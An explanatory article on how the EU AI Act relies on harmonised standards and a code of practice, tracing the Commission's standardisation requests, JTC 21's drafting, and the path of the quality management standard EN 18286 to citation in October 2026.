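# EU harmonised standards for the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models

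## How EU law leaves technical detail to standards and codes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. It bans a handful of uses and places different duties on firms that sell AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and on developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The legislators wrote most of these duties in general terms. Article 15, for instance, requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives neither a figure nor a test. Firms have to look for such details in other documents. For high-risk systems, the legislators intended these to be harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. For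 general-purpose models, the document is currently a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

### The method in use since 1985

The EU began separating general law from technical detail decades before the AI Act. In 1985 its predecessor, the European Community, adopted the New Approach to product rules. The European Commission, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, said this approach confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. For example, the law requires that a toy for small children not choke them. A standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder, and the toy fails if a loose part fits inside it. Engineers can revise the test without legislators having to change the law.

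Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 governs the arrangement today. Under it, three organisations may write European standards. ETSI covers telecommunications, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, covers most other fields. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies. The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision asking one or more of the three to write standards in support of a particular law. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request and, if it satisfies both, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This publication is called citation, and the standard has no special legal effect until it happens.

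Once the standard is cited, a firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the firm complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the firm's compliance has to disprove it. Firms may comply with the law without using the standard, but they then have to argue their case from the law's general wording and risk an authority reading that wording differently.

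The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the amended text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. Each cited standard therefore comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. For example, a firm cannot rely on a standard on logging if an authority objects to its training data.

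CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, to draft the AI standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Within the Commission, the main body involved is the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and follows the work on standards. Its officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers and comment on drafts, but they do not write them.

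The case for leaving the detail to such a committee rests mostly on expertise. According to *Recital 121*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, standards should give providers technical solutions "in line with the state of the art", which a parliament is poorly placed to track. The drawback is a loss of control, since the European Commission, in its reply to the Ombudsman, called standardisation a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based", and accepted that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content so long as the content matches the law. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard. As a fallback, it may also adopt "common specifications" of its own under certain conditions, according to its page on *Article 41* of the Act.

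### Systems and models

The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models and regulates both. An AI system is a working software product that takes an input and infers from it how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component. The definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers models of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. For example, a chatbot is an AI system built on a large language model, and the same model may also be used in a medical scribe and a tool for writing code.

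Chapter III of the Act deals with high-risk AI systems. A system can fall into this class in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that needs an outside assessment before sale under the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. Or it may be intended for one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans or selecting job applicants. In both cases the class depends on what the system is for, not how capable it is, so even a simple statistical program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk.

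Chapter V covers general-purpose models. Their developers cannot know every way customers will use them, so the chapter's duties attach to the model itself, regardless of use. All providers have a basic set of duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional ones. The European Commission's questions and answers on these models describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale along the value chain. Systemic risk is EU law's category for what AI researchers usually call frontier risk.

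The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, when its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A processor that performs 10^15 of them a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such processors running at full speed would take just under twelve days. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

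Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms can produce the same ability from less computation. Under the Act, the Commission can therefore designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must also adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the 2026 amendments left this requirement in place.

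### A hiring tool and a frontier model

A firm might sell CV-screening software that compares each application with the job description, scores the candidates and shows the recruiter a top five. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked cases, treats this kind of tool as high-risk even though the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision and could rank women or people with disabilities lower. The Act exempts from the high-risk category software that only extracts the information in CVs and files it in a searchable database, because this is a narrow procedural task.

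The firm's duties under Chapter III are those of a careful manufacturer. It must:

- run a risk management process and control the quality of its data, including checks for bias
- keep technical documentation and build the software so that it logs events
- give employers usable instructions and make human oversight possible
- reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- operate a quality management system, which extends to monitoring the product after sale.

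Before selling the CV tool, the provider must also carry out its own conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Among the purposes in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently require an outside assessor, according to the recitals to the EU's 2026 amendments. Because no independent body examines the CV tool before employers start using it, a good standard is more valuable to everyone involved.

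The firm would follow the harmonised standards from JTC 21. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one of these, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. For data quality or human oversight, the firm can read drafts and prepare, but it has no finished harmonised standard to rely on.

Now take a company that trains a frontier model with more than 10^25 operations and offers it to businesses in the EU. Under the basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out, the company must:

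- document how it trained and tested the model, and hand this over when the AI Office or a national authority asks
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, is normally exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

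Because the model is over the threshold, the company must also notify the Commission and meet four further duties. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a one-page chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists them as evaluating the model (including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), assessing and mitigating systemic risks, monitoring and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. These duties are at least as open-ended as anything in Chapter III, since the Act does not specify which evaluations to run or how much risk is too much.

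No harmonised standard fills that gap. Article 40 allows for one, which would carry a presumption of conformity, but according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026. The Act lets the company rely on the July 2025 code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published", but the code carries no presumption of conformity. A company that follows neither a standard nor the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

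If the CV firm builds its tool on the frontier company's model, it remains responsible for the tool under Chapter III, and the information that the frontier company must give its customers helps it comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its model guidelines explains that adapting the model would only exceptionally make the CV firm a provider of a general-purpose model with duties of its own. If the frontier company launches a CV-screening product itself, it falls under both chapters. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that a model still counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own commercial system. National authorities would ordinarily supervise a hiring tool, but since the 2026 amendments the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

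### When the duties apply

The two sets of duties now have very different start dates. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, chiefly because the standards and the national authorities were late, but it kept the start date for general-purpose models. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the text of the amending law, except for the date for older models, which comes from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

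| Who has the duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models new to the market, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems in products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

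Chapter V's obligations applied to model providers for a year before fines became possible on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* sets out the AI Office's powers since that date. The office can demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

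The CV firm has until December 2027 to comply, and possibly much longer. Under the amended Article 111, Chapter III applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the chapter's starting date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are covered by the same exemption. A firm that launches its screening tool in November 2027 and does not change the design could therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. However, providers of tools intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

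## What the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write

The Commission issued its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In June 2025 it replaced that request with one that follows the Act's final text. Both versions list the same ten subjects, but the second changed the legal status of the standards, the deadlines and the instructions on what each standard must contain.

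### The first request, made before the Act existed

The first version of the request is the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), also known as C(2023)3215 or M/593. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, though they could have refused. At the time, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still negotiating the Act.

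The Commission started early because standards take years to write. It sent out a first draft of its request in May 2022, according to *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, a CEN-CENELEC article about the European Trade Union Confederation's comments. The Commission wanted the standards ready when the Act began to apply, then expected around the turn of 2025.

The Commission could not request harmonised standards in 2023, because a harmonised standard needs a law to support and there was no AI law yet. It instead asked for "European standards or European standardisation deliverables" in support of its AI policy. The second term covers lesser documents such as technical specifications. The Commission used its 2021 proposal as a guide to what the law would require, and it warned CEN and CENELEC that a request for harmonised standards on the same subjects might follow. The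 deadline was 30 April 2025.

### The replacement of June 2025

The second version, C(2025)3871 or M/613, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). With the Act in force, the Commission could now ask for harmonised standards. The changes were so extensive that it repealed the old decision and wrote a complete new one. It had first planned to amend the old decision, as its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) shows, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/613* still describes the new request as an amendment to M/593.

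By the time of the decision, CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays and the first deadline had passed. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, just under ten weeks after the decision. The decision gives 2025 for both the standards and the final report, although the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides about JTC 21's work, gives August 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

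The decision also includes a clause meant to keep the old request valid if CEN and CENELEC refused the new one, but the clause cites the wrong decision, C(2019)4281. That decision is about measuring ozone-forming compounds in outdoor air, according to the European Commission's *Notification system*, a public list of draft requests. The mistake seems to have had no effect, since JTC 21 carried on with its work under M/613.

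### The ten subjects

The table matches each subject to its main article, following the 2025 decision. For most subjects, that decision only requires the standard to "comprehensively cover all elements" of the article concerned, so the third column also draws on the fuller wording in the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the annexes to the first request. It also uses *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service.

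| Subject | Article | What a standard must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | How to find, assess and reduce the system's risks to people over its whole life, and how to test that the measures work |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | How to collect and prepare data, deal with bias, and check that datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct |
| Record-keeping | 12 | Which events the system must log automatically so that people can trace and monitor what it did |
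| Transparency | 13 | What the instructions must explain about the system's abilities and limits, and how its design can help users interpret the output |
| Human oversight | 14 | Which controls the provider builds in, which it leaves to the user, and how to test that they prevent harm |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | How to choose, measure and declare figures for how well the system does its task |
| Robustness | 15(4) | How the system should cope with errors, faults and unexpected conditions |
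| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | How to protect the training data, the model and the surrounding software from attackers |
| Quality management | 17 | Which procedures the provider's organisation needs to keep its systems compliant, including after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How to check the system and the provider's quality management, whether the provider or an outside body does the checking |

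The request covers Article 9. The decision's recitals and annex both refer to Articles 9 to 15, and the first entry in the annex is for standards that cover every element of Article 9. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the European Commission gave the coverage as "Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43", which omits Article 9.

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no entry of its own. CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

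The request covers ten subjects but leaves the number of standards open. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard that JTC 21 released for public comment in October 2025, describes how the committee divided the work. The first part of prEN 18229 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covers accuracy and robustness. Risk management, datasets and cybersecurity each have their own draft. Narrower standards, such as those on bias and on evaluating computer vision systems, support the main ones.

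In both requests, "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task for which its developers designed it. Statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is only one way of measuring that ability. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had pressed for this distinction. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) points out that a cancer test can have high accuracy and still miss many of the people who are ill. If ten people in a thousand have cancer, a system that declares all thousand healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every case.

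For data, the 2023 annexes mention discrimination through proxies, meaning information that stands in for a protected trait. A CV tool that is never given an applicant's sex might still mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have had children. A standard has to set out how the provider should look for such effects and what to do about them.

The 2025 request omits some of the detail in the 2023 annexes. In 2023, for example, the Commission asked for criteria to judge whether the people who carry out conformity assessments are competent, which the 2025 section on conformity assessment leaves out. The Commission also asked in 2023 for human oversight measures specific to certain kinds of system, including a rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. On human oversight, the 2025 request only refers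 to Article 14.

### How much the standards can fix

The requests call for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, and for metrics specific to certain systems where these are justified. Otherwise, a standard has to offer a range of technical solutions, from which the provider picks those that suit the purpose of its system. The requests do not call for the figures that the Act leaves out, such as a minimum accuracy for hiring software.

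The JRC explained that the same standards must work for medical devices, credit scoring and exam marking, so they may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system. A standard can instead prescribe how a provider chooses its threshold, what evidence it needs for the choice and how it measures the result. The JRC took much the same view of logging, robustness and human oversight. For the CV firm, this means the accuracy standard will probably not set a threshold, so the firm will have to set one itself and show why it is appropriate.

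This is very different from the toy standard and its test cylinder, and JTC 21 has to strike a difficult balance. The JRC warned that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and that a long list of abstract requirements would burden firms without telling them what to do. The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems.

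The requests also limit how new the content can be. Standards must reflect the "state of the art", which both decisions define as good practice based on consolidated findings in science, technology and experience. This does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental. The definition works for lifts but is harder to apply to AI, where, as the JRC noted, techniques often move quickly from laboratories into products.

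### Fundamental rights, participation and reports

Product standards traditionally protect health and safety. The AI standards must also reduce risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Both decisions oblige CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on these rights and on data protection. In its January 2025 draft, the European Commission acknowledged that nobody had previously built on product safety law to develop detailed technical specifications, such as test methods, for finding and mitigating risks to fundamental rights in high-risk AI. The final decision says only that the subject matter is complex and novel.

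The Commission also requires CEN and CENELEC to facilitate appropriate representation and effective participation of everyone with a stake in the standards, including small firms, consumer organisations and trade unions. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) was stricter. It required CEN and CENELEC to "ensure" the involvement of small firms and civil society, and to report any "undue interference" that threatened the public interest. The adopted text of 2023 dropped the reporting duty.

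It did keep a statement that the public interest should have a prominent role. Shrishak welcomed this but found it unclear how the Commission would check it, given that some participants have business models that may not serve the public interest. The doubt was reasonable, since neither decision sets a minimum share for any group or a penalty for poor representation. The 2025 text no longer contains the statement and refers instead to the Act's own aim of a "balanced representation of interests".

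The Commission checks the work mainly through progress reports. Under the 2023 decision, CEN and CENELEC had to submit a work programme within four months and then report every six months. The reports had to explain what they had done about participation, fundamental rights and data protection, and how they had taken ETSI's work into account. The 2025 decision shortened the reporting interval to three months, although the interval is still six months in the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. The decision also added a duty to show "best efforts" towards the Act's objectives. Because of the August deadline, the final report was due before the first three months were over.

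The 2025 decision also sets rules for the drafting itself, most of which concern what a standard may claim to cover:

- A standard must separate the clauses that a firm needs for compliance with the Act from those it does not need.
- If it defines a term differently from the Act, it must point this out and state that the Act's definition prevails.
- It should avoid chains of references, in which one standard sends the reader to a second and the second to a third.
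- If it depends on another standard, it may not claim to cover the legal requirements dealt with there.

In CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft, these rules appear in the annex that matches clauses to articles. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management to include a risk management system, and the annex lists this requirement as covered only if that system complies with Article 9. It lists Article 17(2), on adapting quality management to the provider's size, as not covered.

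### Why international standards did not suffice

JTC 21 could draw on AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had been writing for years. Long-standing agreements allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC work as European standards. Adoption is usually preferred because it lets a company follow one standard in many countries. For the AI Act, however, the European Commission specified in the 2025 decision that an international standard should not serve as the basis unless it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions.

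The most obvious candidate for Article 17 was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that helps an organisation set up a management system for its AI. The European Commission assessed it and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and in the aim of the management system.

Existing international AI standards, as the JRC described them, tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act addresses harm to other people. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For example, a firm might use a CV tool that ranks older applicants lower. If the firm considered only risks to its own objectives, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, and these seemed unlikely, it might reasonably leave the tool alone. The Act requires the firm to consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of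 them ever finds out.

The JRC also found that international standards often focus on the organisation as a whole, whereas the Act regulates individual products from design to use. The standards also did not yet cover many modern systems, such as those built on generative AI.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new quality management standard. The draft uses the Act's concept of risk and explicitly counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. It defines quality as compliance with the law alone, whereas ISO's general quality standard also includes satisfying customers' expectations. Much of the draft still resembles ISO/IEC 42001. It has a table matching the clauses of the two standards and copies one passage, on documenting failures to meet requirements, word for word. A firm that already follows the international standard should be able to reuse many of its procedures, but its existing certificate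 does not prove that it meets Article 17.

JTC 21 is still using some international work, including one joint ISO/IEC project on logging and another on evaluating language systems. The JRC also saw useful material in ISO/IEC work on transparency and in the established ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. These topics are mostly technical, so the question of whose risk counts is less important.

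### What the requests leave out

Both requests cover only high-risk systems, and only part of the law on those. The articles they list are mostly about what providers must do. The ten subjects do not include the separate duties of deployers, such as an employer who uses the CV tool. They also do not include the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, for which the European Commission is relying on another code of practice.

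Energy use is a more surprising gap, because Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to also ask for documents on improving AI systems' resource performance, for example by reducing their energy consumption. None of the ten subjects covers this, although the quality management draft has a clause on environmental sustainability.

The request does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers in Chapter V. The 2025 decision has "high-risk AI-systems" in its title, and the JRC stated that the request excludes the obligations for models. The European Commission's list of draft requests has two entries on AI, from December 2022 and January 2025, which are the drafts of the two decisions described here.

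The standards can still cover a general-purpose model when it is a component of a high-risk system. The JRC expected the standards to work for every high-risk system, including one built on such a model. If the CV firm uses a frontier company's model, it will have to test the finished tool for bias and accuracy in hiring. The Commission has not asked CEN and CENELEC to cover whether the same model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

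## How a request becomes a standard with legal effect

EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to go from a Commission request to citation in the Official Journal. This took almost three years and five months from the first request. Most of the dates in the table come from Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial intelligence*; CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which tracks the standard's progress; and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

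| Step | Who acts | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | European Commission | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Approval of the work item | CEN and CENELEC | October 2024 | about 17 months |
| Start of the public enquiry | JTC 21 submits its draft | 30 October 2025 | about 12 months |
| End of the public enquiry | National standards bodies vote and comment | 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
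| Close of the Formal Vote | National standards bodies | 11 June 2026 | 20 weeks |
| Final approval | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Citation | European Commission | 14 October 2026 | 94 days |

### From work item to approval

A committee starts a standard by registering a work item, which gives the future document a title and a scope. CEN and CENELEC did not approve the work item for a European standard until October 2024. One likely reason for the delay is that ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, already covered many of the same topics. According to Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the final text of the Act.

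JTC 21 gave the drafting to its Working Group 2, which also handles the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation representing small firms, leads the group. The experts in a working group look for consensus on a text, and the national standards bodies then vote on it.

The quality management standard took about a year to draft. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the draft gives 10 September 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, when the draft goes out for comment, and JTC 21 missed that date by seven weeks. The standard was the first of the AI Act standards to reach the enquiry, but it did so two months after the Commission had wanted the whole set finished.

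The public enquiry lasted twelve weeks, during which the national standards bodies voted and commented on the draft. The 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, such as the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer group ANEC, could also comment. Anyone else with an interest could comment through their national body.

The draft still contained errors, including a bibliography entry that gave 1828 as the year of the AI Act's original publication and a legal annex that combined the number of the 2025 request with the reference of the 2023 decision it had replaced. Some later changes were substantive. The final scope, as CEN gives it, adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service, and no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system.

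The Formal Vote follows the enquiry, and in it the national bodies accept or reject the finished text. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed AI standards to skip this vote, but EN 18286 went through it. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, almost six months before its due date. Ratification, the last internal step, comes after the vote, which probably explains why CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June, while Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July.

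CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Each member must adopt every European standard unchanged as a national standard, so firms buy a national edition. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a German edition dated September 2026, priced from €149.80.

The British edition came out in July. On 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement by the UK's standards body, BSI, described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". That was twelve weeks premature, because the Commission had not yet cited the standard. BSI knew this, since the slides for its webinar two days earlier (BSI, 2026) give the standard's status as "not yet cited". The claim was also too broad, because the standard covers only a small part of the Act.

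### What the standard requires of a provider

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft of October 2025 covers a provider's work from first planning to the withdrawal of its product. The provider must first list the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and write a strategy for meeting them. For each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy, it then chooses how to comply. It may use a cited harmonised standard, common specifications from the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution.

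If the provider takes either of the last two options, it must document and justify its measures and produce objective evidence that they meet the requirement. Until the Commission cites more standards or adopts common specifications, the CV-screening firm has to do this for its risk management, data, logging and almost everything else that Chapter III requires of the product.

The next part requires the firm's top managers to adopt a quality policy, provide enough people and time, and decide who is responsible for what. They must assign one specific role to oversee risk management and approve the measures that reduce risk. The firm may outsource any of these tasks, but it remains responsible for the result.

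For the product itself, the firm must define the intended purpose and translate the legal requirements into features that its developers can build and test. Its test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for deciding whether a result is acceptable. For example, the CV firm might decide that its tool passes only if it shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other. Under the draft, the firm must set such a measure before it tests, but it chooses both the measure and the figure. Another firm could choose five points and conform equally well to this standard.

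Some of the draft's more demanding passages are only recommendations. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for advice. In an example about a system for recruiting or managing workers, the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about possible harms. But the clause this example illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a provider that consulted nobody could still claim to follow the standard.

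After the sale, the provider has to monitor each system until nobody uses it, investigate serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The draft allows two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for any other serious incident. The provider must also correct failures in its procedures, check whether the same failure affects its other products, and review the whole quality management system at planned intervals.

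Managing suppliers may be the hardest part for a small firm. The draft requires the provider to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance, and keep what they supply under the control of its quality management system. This is manageable when the supplier is a contractor who labels data. If the CV firm builds on a frontier company's model, it can test the model and record which version it uses, but it has little power to inspect how the developer works or to stop the developer from changing the model.

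According to BSI's webinar slides, the structure follows Article 17 "rather than a generic MSS logic" (the usual pattern of management system standards). The slides also note that neither ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides the compliance strategy that the Act requires.

### What Annex ZA covers

In the enquiry draft, Annex ZA, the table that matches clauses to articles, covers all thirteen points of Article 17(1), which list what a quality management system must contain. It also covers Article 72, on monitoring products after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The annex does not cover what the documentation must contain.

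The annex has no entries for Articles 10 and 12 to 15, which cover data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9, on risk management, appears only as the condition on one point of Article 17.

Suppose the CV firm follows EN 18286 fully, and an authority then finds that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The authority must presume that the firm's quality management system complies with the Act. It need not presume anything about the training data or the tool's accuracy, so it can still pursue the firm under Articles 10 and 15. The firm's records might help the authority, because they would show what the firm tested and which results it accepted.

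The gaps can be narrow. The annex covers Article 17's requirement that providers have procedures for reporting serious incidents. It does not mention Article 73, which contains the duty to report them, although the draft includes reporting deadlines. A firm that reports a death after three weeks therefore cannot rely on the presumption, even if its procedures are excellent.

The legal basis for the presumption is also in some doubt. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request describes it as applying to the "essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15", which leaves out Article 17. The draft itself places the essential requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which does not include Article 17 either. On this reading, the only essential requirement in the annex is the sentence about technical documentation. The Commission clearly takes a wider view, since it requested a standard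 on Article 17 and assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against that article. The unclear wording could still be a problem for a firm in a dispute with an authority.

The standards bodies' publicity makes EN 18286 sound more comprehensive than the draft is. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", and their approval notice lists human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity among the subjects it addresses. The draft mentions all three, but it mostly requires the provider to have a process for them and refers to other standards for the substance. Those other standards are not finished.

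### The Commission's review

The Commission may cite a harmonised standard only after checking that it satisfies the request and the law. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the Commission to do this check jointly with the standards organisations. CEN-CENELEC (2023) acknowledged in webinar slides that those organisations lacked the resources and usually relied on the Commission's outside experts, known as HAS consultants. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* describes the arrangement with these consultants that has been in place since August 2022.

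Since October 2023, the committee and the consultants have used the same checklist to assess the committee's draft. The CEN-CENELEC Management Centre rejects a draft that arrives without the committee's completed checklist, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023). Neither the enquiry nor the Formal Vote can then begin.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission picked out the criteria that matter most for AI:

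- The requirements should be coherent with EU law, and the standard should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably.
- The wording should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be appropriate and reproducible, so that anyone can verify objectively whether a product complies.
- Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and not the firm that makes it or that firm's competence or resources.

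For the AI Act, the Commission decided to do the assessment itself, with staff from the AI Office and support from the JRC. One of the two AI Office units it named for this work also supplies most of the officials who observe JTC 21's meetings and advise on drafts. The Commission explained that these officials can spot problems early, whereas under the outside consultants finished standards had commonly turned out to be unfit for citation. But the final reviewers are partly judging a text that their own colleagues helped to shape, so their review is less independent than one by outsiders would be.

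The Commission tried this approach in February 2025, two months before the first request's deadline. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

The quality management draft that came out eight months later deals with the second problem by having no normative references, so a provider can apply it without any other document. Under the draft, the risk management draft, prEN 18228, "can be used" but is not required. This allowed JTC 21 to finish the quality management standard, EN 18286, while the risk management standard was still a working draft. The drawback is that, under Annex ZA, the presumption for risk management depends on compliance that the provider must prove by other means.

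### A product checklist applied to an organisation

Read literally, the criterion about products should have ruled out EN 18286, because a quality management standard is almost by definition about the organisation. The enquiry draft also has a clause on resources and staff competence, the two things that the checklist excludes. Under that clause, the provider "shall determine and provide the resources needed" and shall ensure that its staff are competent.

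The best explanation is that the Act left no alternative. Article 17 regulates the provider's organisation, and one of its thirteen points is about managing resources. The Commission had asked for a standard covering every element of the article, so a draft that covered only the product would have failed both the request and the criterion on coherence with EU law. The checklist suits standards for products like toys and lifts, where the law mainly regulates the object on sale. Its product criterion presumably has to be set aside when the law regulates the manufacturer.

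The draft also appears to reflect a compromise. Annex ZA lists the subclause on resources, because Article 17 explicitly requires resource management, but omits those on competence, quality objectives, corrective action and periodic review. The omitted subclauses are normal parts of a management system, and a firm that claims to follow the standard has to apply them, but they do not directly support any presumption of conformity.

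The separation is far from complete. One subclause listed in the annex sets a competence requirement, that the provider put staff "with relevant expertise and experience" in charge of quality management. Another requires a system that accords with the whole document, which includes everything the annex left out. The Commission still cited the standard, so it evidently did not regard the criterion as an absolute bar.

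The other criteria also work differently here. A toy standard contains a test that any laboratory can repeat, whereas the quality management draft contains no test of an AI system and requires the provider to make its own tests reproducible. An auditor can verify that the CV firm wrote down a limit for bias and ran the test it had planned, but cannot tell from EN 18286 whether the limit was strict enough.

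Smith explains that the rule on arbitrary choices prevents a European standard from letting a provider select from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The draft sets out obligations that apply to every provider. It still uses phrases such as "as applicable" and "as appropriate" quite often, and it lets the provider set the acceptance limits. But the provider must now usually record its reasons, which an authority can examine.

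### Citation and afterwards

The Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026. Citation came 94 days after final approval, a short time compared with how long CEN and CENELEC took to register and draft the standard. The Commission's early involvement probably helped, but this was also only one standard, on a subject with decades of existing practice.

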